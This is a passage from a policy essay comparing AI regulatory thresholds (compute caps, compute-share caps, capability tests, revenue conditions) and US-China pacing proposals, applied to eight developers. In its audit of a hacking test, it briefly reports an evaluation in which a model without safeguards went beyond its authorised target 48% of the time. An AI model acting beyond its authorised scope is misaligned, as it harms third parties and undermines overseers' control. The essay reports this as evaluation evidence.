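Developers had already trained models above the cap, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum.

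Suppose the leading country's largest run takes 10^27 FLOP and its rival's takes 10^26 (both figures are invented). A cap on new runs would change the leader's advantage.

| Cap on each new run | Leader's next run | Rival's next run | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10 times |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 times |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | None |

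Suppose the leading country's largest training run uses 10^27 operations and its rival's uses 10^26. A cap between those two figures restrains only the leader, whose advantage in new runs disappears once the rival grows to the cap. A cap of 10^24 restrains both, but the leader has to shrink its largest runs by a factor of 1,000 and the rival by a factor of 100.

The table leaves out existing models. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep using them, so the leader would keep its 10^27 model while everyone else was barred from building an equal. This is grandfathering, much as GWP* favours countries that built up their herds early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American technological lead. The United States would lose its chance to extend that lead, but its companies would still have the best models if they kept their weights secure.

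A ban on research into better algorithms would close a gap in the treaty, but it would also protect this head start. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country limited to training runs of 10^24 FLOP would match a model trained today with 10^27 FLOP in a little over six years. They therefore want to ban research that advances frontier AI, and to limit larger permitted runs to a list of approved techniques.

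Countries with little compute would rarely want to train a model above 10^24 FLOP. The approval rule would affect them more because it starts at about $3,000 of computing. A Brazilian university that wanted to spend $20,000 on training a Portuguese medical model would need written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the treaty's technical body had exempted such models. A country that refused to join would be denied AI chips.

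### A cap on the share of compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes capping the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research, which includes training better models. Its paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), suggests that each company log all its work, sort it into categories and publish each category's share of compute after an independent audit. The paper's example company would cut its capabilities share from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement.

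The proposal was written for companies, but two governments could apply it to their own industries. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much total AI compute as China. In a simple example, China has 100 units of compute, the US has 900, and both now spend 64% of their compute on research.

| Who accepts a cap of 15% | American research compute | Chinese research compute | American advantage |
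|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 576 | 64 | 9 times |
| Both countries | 135 | 15 | 9 times |
| The United States only | 135 | 64 | 2.1 times |

A shared percentage therefore preserves the leader's advantage exactly, however strict it is, which makes it the clearest case of grandfathering among these proposals. The United States could go first without losing its lead, since it would still have about twice as much research compute as China.

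The last row assumes that American companies pool their compute, which antitrust law makes difficult. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If only the American laboratory accepted a 15% cap, it would have 52.5 units for research, while the Chinese laboratory would have 64. Stricter limits would also reverse the national comparison. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for anything else, or 45 units for the whole United States.

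Cutting research compute slows research by a smaller proportion than the cut. Parrack thinks 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. On that assumption, a cut from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed.

A national share cap would restrict small developers as well as large ones, so a government would have to exempt newcomers if it wanted to help them. Countries that only buy AI services might gain. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and some of that extra capacity could go abroad.

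### A cap on capability

The third kind of line limits how capable a model may be, or how soon its developer may use it. Under an absolute ceiling, the leader has to stop first, and its rival continues until it reaches the same level. The leader then keeps only advantages such as having more chips to run its models. Countries without developers have no models of their own to limit, but they have to do without better models from abroad.

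Lifland and colleagues propose a moving limit that applies only to AI research. A company could use a model to automate that research only after perhaps nine months had passed since the model finished training. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also calls for speed limits on self-improvement. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

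If both countries accept the same delay, the gap between their research tools doesn't change. If only the United States accepts it, the effect on the gap depends on how far behind China is.

- With a delay of nine months, American researchers use models that are nine months old, while their Chinese competitors use ones equivalent to American models from three months ago. The Chinese tools are six months ahead.
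- With a delay of 60 to 90 days, American tools stay level or up to a month ahead.

If China is nine months behind, even the nine-month delay would only bring the two countries' research tools level, and a delay of 60 to 90 days would leave the American tools six or seven months ahead. How much the United States would lose by adopting a limit alone therefore depends on the size of the gap.

### How far behind China is, and why

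Published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary a lot. Most of China's leading models are open-weight and most of America's are closed, so the comparison is often also one between open and closed models. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, before that model came out, Epoch AI had put the open-weight gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

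These figures measure different things, and the nine months is a forecast. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a gap of only 2.7% in overall performance from Stanford's AI Index, but a percentage on a benchmark can't be converted directly into months. Comparisons of released models also leave out the models that companies keep for their own researchers, which matter most for a limit on automated research.

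People disagree even more about the reasons for the small gap. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, according to Reuters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

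Each government has an interest in its own explanation of China's progress. Washington has a stronger case for restricting access to American models if they are the source of that progress, while Beijing would rather credit its own engineers. A paper on Anthropic's website also attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models partly to loopholes in export controls, and Anthropic competes with the companies the paper describes. Moonshot's engineers reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by changing its training. This suggests they have considerable skill, but it doesn't show how much they learned from American models.

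Who would lose from an American slowdown depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. A purely American limit might hardly change the gap if distillation explains most of China's progress, but the gap would close if distillation is one factor among several. A cap on training compute does little to limit distillation, since compute counts normally leave out the parent model. Parrack adds that a lead is "functionally illusory" if another country can take it by stealing weights or secrets, so the United States might gain more from better security than from a few extra months of research.

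### Why China distrusts a shared slowdown

Chinese commentators expect a shared slowdown to protect the American lead. Qi quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua on the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. The commentary argues that if a joint slowdown relies on model tests, compute monitoring and outside checks, American industry standards could become the template for international rules and make it harder for China to catch up.

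This suspicion has some basis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presents pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead, and in his November essay he supports coordination with China alongside continued export controls. He has safety reasons for slowing down and says he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But a Chinese negotiator who reads both essays would see an offer to slow down together while China stays behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy moved from preventing misuse of AI in general to slowing China.

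Some American proposals explicitly aim to keep the United States ahead. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes matching the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. If an H200 performs 10^15 operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 running at 40% of its peak could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and two million chips would fill 20 such clusters. Chipmakers have their own reasons to favour sales. According to Lawfare, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

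The naval treaty that Scher and colleagues cite also shows the risk of fixed ratios. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan accepted the ratio in 1922, came to resent it and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. The threat might get China to negotiate, but a country that signs under threat has a strong motive to cheat or leave, so the terms would matter as much as the threat.

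China would probably accept only a line that lets its companies catch up, such as a cap set between the sizes of the two countries' largest training runs. The United States would accept this only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than parity with China, and its export policy suggests the opposite. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and strictly enforcing them, and predicts a middle path.

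The US and China would not take each other's figures on trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't depend on trust. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, explains why a unilateral slowdown fails and surveys methods that each country could use to check the other. In November 2026, the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues examined the possibilities and limits of joint verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Simpler measures are easier to verify. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can decide whether an experiment is capabilities research, so a share cap is harder to enforce between rivals than a cap on training runs.

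### What governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi have not agreed on any threshold. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 they set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If diplomats use that term for all AI, it will be harder to write a treaty that bans only superintelligence.

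The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This condition applies to how armies use AI, regardless of how capable the model is.

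Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Each position suits the country's interests, because the country ahead in AI has more to lose from a common line, and the country behind can support cooperation in general without accepting a particular threshold.

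Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced topics include no compute limit or test score. However, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. That point could become a threshold if the negotiators defined it. The G20 would give countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa a say that they don't have in talks between Washington and Beijing, although most of the world's governments are not members.

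### Countries without frontier developers

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without binding anyone else, the next contender might catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs countries that have no frontier developers today, which gives those countries some bargaining power.

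Governments of countries with little compute can make much the same equity argument that poorer countries make about methane. Their countries did not create the risk, and a freeze would begin after American and Chinese companies had built their best models. The United States has nine times China's compute and about a quarter of its population, so it has more than 35 times as much compute per person. Many countries have hardly any. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling for efforts to help developing countries build AI capacity. China drafted it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. A treaty that denied developing countries chips and required foreign approval for a $3,000 training run would make that capacity harder to build.

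The reply is that risk should set the line, because a dangerous model would threaten people everywhere, whoever built it. This argument is stronger for AI than for methane. Warming depends on total emissions, so governments can divide an emissions budget among countries, and one country's restraint makes room for another's emissions. But a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, so giving every country an equal right to train such a model would increase the danger to all of them, including the countries the allowance was meant to help.

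But somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments could require companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would impose a risk of about 11% on everybody. People in Kenya or Peru would face that risk without having chosen the limit, and would probably receive less of the profit. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessments are subjective, which makes them vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

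A treaty can set one limit for safety reasons and still treat countries fairly in other ways. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built its own weapons. A similar bargain for AI could include guaranteed access to existing models and computing power, free approval for small training runs, and limits on how long the leading countries may keep an advantage that the treaty protects.

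Scher and colleagues offer part of this. Their preamble includes a promise to preserve access to the benefits of AI, they suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join, and the members of the agreement's Executive Council would pay for its regular budget. But the United States and China would be the council's only initial members. Each could veto a change to the thresholds, and India or Brazil would get a seat only if both agreed.

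## Comparing six rules on the same developers

Rogelj and Schleussner showed how much the choice of methane metric matters by applying several metrics to one list of countries. The same exercise works for AI thresholds, using one list of developers, the best public figures for each, and several rules.

Six of the eight developers below are real: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot. The other two are an invented start-up and an invented university laboratory. The start-up earns $5 million a year and fine-tunes Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro to find security flaws, using 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $300,000. The laboratory trains a protein-design model from scratch with 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $30,000.

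### The public figures

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (2025): about 6.4 × 10^25 | Above $10 billion (mid-2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026): 100% on ExploitBench, 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Anthropic | Most 2026 models: 10^26 or less | Above $5 billion (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026): 164 on the index |
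| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023): about 5 × 10^25 | About $350 billion (2024) | — |
| Amazon | — | About $640 billion (2024) | Ergo (December 2026): about six months behind the best closed models |
| Mistral | Large 4 (2026): about 2 to 3 × 10^25, calculated below | — | Large 4: 62% on the coding test DeepSWE |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025): about 3 × 10^24 | — | Kimi K3 (July 2026): 32% on ExploitBench |
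| Start-up (invented) | 10^24 of fine-tuning | $5 million | Close to Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| University (invented) | 10^23 | None | Can't take these tests |

The revenue figures are old but good enough, because all four companies passed $500 million long ago. Google's figure covers all of its parent company, Alphabet. Mistral and Moonshot are private, so a regulator would have to ask them for their revenue.

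The compute figures are much weaker. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no entry for Amazon, but that is thin evidence, because Amazon was not among the seven companies with enough known hardware whose recent releases Epoch AI reviewed. Epoch AI also estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the seven checks it lists, the error moved a model from below the European threshold to above it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25.

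Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the Commission's formula. The newer Kimi models may have used much more training compute.

Mistral has published enough about its hardware for a rough calculation. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of that on average, the total is

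4,000 × 5,184,000 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights. If it kept all 4,000 chips busy, the total rises to 2.8 × 10^25. The total stays above 10^25 unless the chips averaged less than about 15% of their peak, and it could hardly have reached 10^26.

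The ability scores come from different tests and different testers. The 100% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 browser flaws, comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, while Kimi K3's 32% comes from British and American government testers. Mistral's 62% comes from its own chart, which puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at 61% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 57%. Franzen points out that the test's public leaderboard shows different results when it uses each model's best set-up. Ergo's figure comes from the same December calculation by Sebastian Raschka that put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind.

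The same index can give one model two different scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives it 169. New test results may account for some or all of the difference. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index, and the new method gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

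### Eight developers under six rules

Three of the six rules exist in law or have a clear legal precedent: 10^25 FLOP, 10^26 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP plus $500 million in annual revenue. The fourth covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which is one of the conditions in Anthropic's proposal. The fifth covers any model that scores at least 30% on ExploitBench, an invented pass mark low enough to include Kimi K3.

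The sixth rule covers the five fastest-moving developers, as SB 27 would. Nobody publishes a ranking by speed, so the table instead uses the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power each was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI led with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta with 1 million and SpaceX's AI arm with 0.6 million.

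| Developer | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | $1 billion research spending | 30% on ExploitBench | Five fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | covered | likely | likely | covered | covered | likely |
| Anthropic | covered | likely | likely | covered | likely | likely |
| Google | covered | likely | likely | covered | *needs a test* | likely |
| Amazon | **developer knows** | **developer knows** | **developer knows** | likely | *needs a test* | unlikely |
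| Mistral | likely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | *needs a test* | unlikely |
| Moonshot | **developer knows** | **developer knows** | **developer knows** | **developer knows** | covered | unlikely |
| Start-up | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | likely | not covered |
| University | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Seven of the 48 cells depend on figures that only the developer has, and all seven are for Amazon or Moonshot. Another three need someone to run the hacking test, which a regulator could do itself with access to the model. It could download Mistral's model, but it would need permission to test a closed model with the safeguards off.

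### Why each developer's status changes

All six rules probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the choice of rule affects which of their models are covered. A threshold of 10^25 would cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and one of 10^26 perhaps only the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus are below 10^26 and that the Mythos and Fable models are above it. After Anthropic's disclosure he halved his estimate of the hardware behind the earlier Opus models, so even careful outside estimates can be far off. The research-spending rule and the five-fastest rule don't depend on how much compute each model used, because they cover the whole company, including models it never releases.

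OpenAI easily passes the research-spending test. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Its research compute alone therefore cost around $8 billion in 2025. Anthropic also passes, even if only a tenth of its chips did research, because renting all of them for a year at $1.80 an hour each would cost about $19 billion.

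Under the first three rules, Amazon's status depends entirely on compute, because its revenue is too high to exempt it. California's SB 53 counts the sales of a developer's affiliates (companies under common control), so Amazon takes on the heavier duties if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, however little it earns from AI. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, but a minority stake doesn't make it responsible for Anthropic's models. The research-spending rule very probably covers Amazon.

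The 10^25-operation threshold covers Mistral, but almost none of the other rules do. Running at 40% of their peak, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours, while Mistral's 4,000 chips would need more than nine months. Mistral's research spending is probably well below $1 billion. Renting its chips for a year would cost about $160 million at the H100's price per operation, and its 300-person science team might cost another $150 million, assuming $500,000 per person. Mistral expects to add training capacity, so its coverage could change.

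On the available evidence, Moonshot's status changes the most across the six rules. Its last model with a known compute figure was below every compute threshold, yet Kimi K3 passes the hacking test. Raising the pass mark to 40% would exempt Kimi K3, and testers would then have to determine whether Kimi K3.1 Pro passes. Moonshot's place in the sixth column depends on what "fastest" means. It is not among the five largest users of compute, but its score on its own hacking test more than doubled between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. A ranking by recent improvement might well include it and drop a larger company.

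The hacking test is the only rule that reaches the start-up, which inherits most of its model's ability from Moonshot. The European rule can still impose lighter duties on it. If Moonshot doesn't disclose its compute and the model has no systemic-risk classification, the Commission's fallback limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning. The start-up exceeds that, so it becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model and must prepare documents, but it has none of the heavier duties.

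No rule covers the university, even if its protein model could help somebody design a toxin. Biden's executive order had a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, and the university's training run would have been right at that threshold.

The two compute thresholds will probably cover more similar sets of models over time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and their growth rates imply about 77 above 10^25. By the end of 2028, they expect 81 above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. The higher threshold would then cover about half of the models the lower one covers, up from less than a third, and a company of Mistral's size might be above both.

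### A model audit of two rules

The hacking test and California's rule differ the most. California's rule covers only companies that have $500 million in revenue and train models with 10^26 FLOP, while the hacking test can cover anyone whose model is good at exploiting software. Applying the five questions from the methane dispute shows what each choice involves.

1. *What harm does the measure stand for?* California's compute condition stands loosely for catastrophic risk in general. Its revenue condition stands for the ability to pay and has nothing to do with danger. The test is much closer to one harm, hacking, and is no use for others, such as biological weapons. It also measures ability, not behaviour. OpenAI built an evaluation after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time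 and GPT-6 Astra never did, although GPT-6 Astra is the much better hacker. Legislators who fear criminals would regulate GPT-6 Astra first, and those who fear the model itself might start with GPT-5.6 Sol.

2. *Over what period does it count?* California counts compute over a model's whole training but revenue only for the previous calendar year. A developer whose sales take off in January therefore keeps the lighter duties until the following January. A test score describes the model on the day of the test. Three weeks of extra training raised Mistral Large 4's coding and cyber defence scores, so a rule based on the preview version could have given the wrong answer by the end of the month.

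3. *From what baseline does it start?* Neither rule gives developers credit for their own past, which avoids the grandfathering problem with GWP*. But the test needs some view of what attackers can already do. The start-up's model may add little to what anyone can download from Moonshot, and the rule would cover it all the same. SB 53 has a version of this baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk. It excludes information that people can already get from public sources, unless the source is another foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's that gives the same dangerous answers.

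4. *Whom would a change add or release?* Lowering California's compute condition to 10^25 would probably add Mistral, and perhaps Amazon and Moonshot. Mistral would get only the lighter duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. Lowering the pass mark on the hacking test from 30% to 20% would add GLM-5.2, which scored 24%, along with start-ups that fine-tune it. The test's list is harder to draw up in advance because most of the models have no published score.

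5. *Who may revise it, and when?* Only the Legislature can change California's numbers. The pass mark belongs to whoever writes the law, but the researchers who maintain the test control what 30% means. GPT-6 Astra has already scored 100%, so somebody will soon have to replace the test, and the replacement will reset the threshold.

According to the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others, one of its contributors now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports. The one at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also co-led the expert study that Newsom requested. None of this shows that their advice was biased. But there are few experts on frontier AI, and the companies they help to regulate hire many of them, so a legislature that delegates revisions to experts should publish the experts' interests.

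A law could use both rules if the test triggered only duties a start-up can afford, such as reporting incidents and restricting who can use the model.

### Signs of a badly chosen threshold

Several of the problems in the two tables are visible before a law takes effect.

- Nobody can explain what becomes dangerous at the number. The 10^26 threshold began as a placeholder, and later bills copied it.
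- Honest estimates put the same model on both sides, as with Qwen-2.5 72B.
- A detail that nobody debated decides who is covered. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how precise the numbers must be. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as the 16-bit kind, so two runs of equal length on the same chips could differ more than fourfold in their count.
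- A developer can change its status without changing its model, for instance by moving engineers from its research budget to its product budget.
- The unknown cells belong to developers that the regulator can't compel to answer. A Californian official has little hold over Moonshot, whose model anyone in the state can download.
- The number of covered models is about to multiply, and the law sets no date for a review or allows changes in only one direction.
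- The sponsors have not published a list of who would be covered.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and every rule in the table shows at least one of these signs. A legislator should worry more when a rule shows several of them and imposes heavy duties.

Developers have chosen not to disclose some of the missing figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published their pretraining loss curves, which, as Kaplan writes, laboratories rarely share. If they can publish these measures of how well their models predict text, they could confidentially give a regulator each model's training compute.

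### Where the comparison with greenhouse gases fails

A climate metric adds gases together, so a small error in methane's conversion rate causes a small error in a country's total. An AI threshold only sorts models into two groups, so a small error near the threshold can decide whether the duties apply at all. The closest climate parallel is the New York dairy farm. Under a fixed national target, a country that gives its methane less weight can also cut less elsewhere, or leave other countries to cut more. But if a regulator exempts Mistral, OpenAI takes on no extra duties to make up for it, and the burden falls on anyone harmed by a model the threshold misses.

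Scientists also understand methane's physics far better than anyone understands how training compute relates to danger. Allen and Rogelj could agree on what GWP* measures while disagreeing about fairness. Bommasani and colleagues write of "the immaturity of the scientific foundations of modern AI", and for that reason they accept simulations and historical cases as evidence. Interested parties can therefore dispute the facts about AI as well as the values. When a laboratory reports that its models are safe below some threshold, few outsiders can check, so its stake in the answer should count for more in judging the claim than the farm lobby's did in the methane dispute.

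AI thresholds mostly burden companies, while climate metrics burden countries. A company can merge, move its headquarters, sell its AI unit or close. Inflection AI reported a model at the European threshold in November 2023, and by the following spring Microsoft had hired most of its staff. The objection to grandfathering relied on arguments about equal shares per person, which make little sense for companies because few people think each company has a right to an equal amount of training compute. These arguments apply again when a treaty limits what whole countries may build. Companies can also pass the cost of a threshold on to customers, who may never have heard of it.

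Finally, AI has no body with the standing of the IPCC. Governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's reports line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, is the best candidate for a similar role. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025.

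But the report recommends no policies, and its writers have the final say over the text. That protects their independence but leaves governments less committed to the results. The report also publishes no values that a regulator could adopt as climate negotiators adopted 28 for methane. One useful value would be the least training compute known to have produced a given score on a fixed test, updated every year with its range of uncertainty. Governments would still have to decide which score matters and what duties follow from it, but the updates would show them when models well below a compute threshold had become as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.
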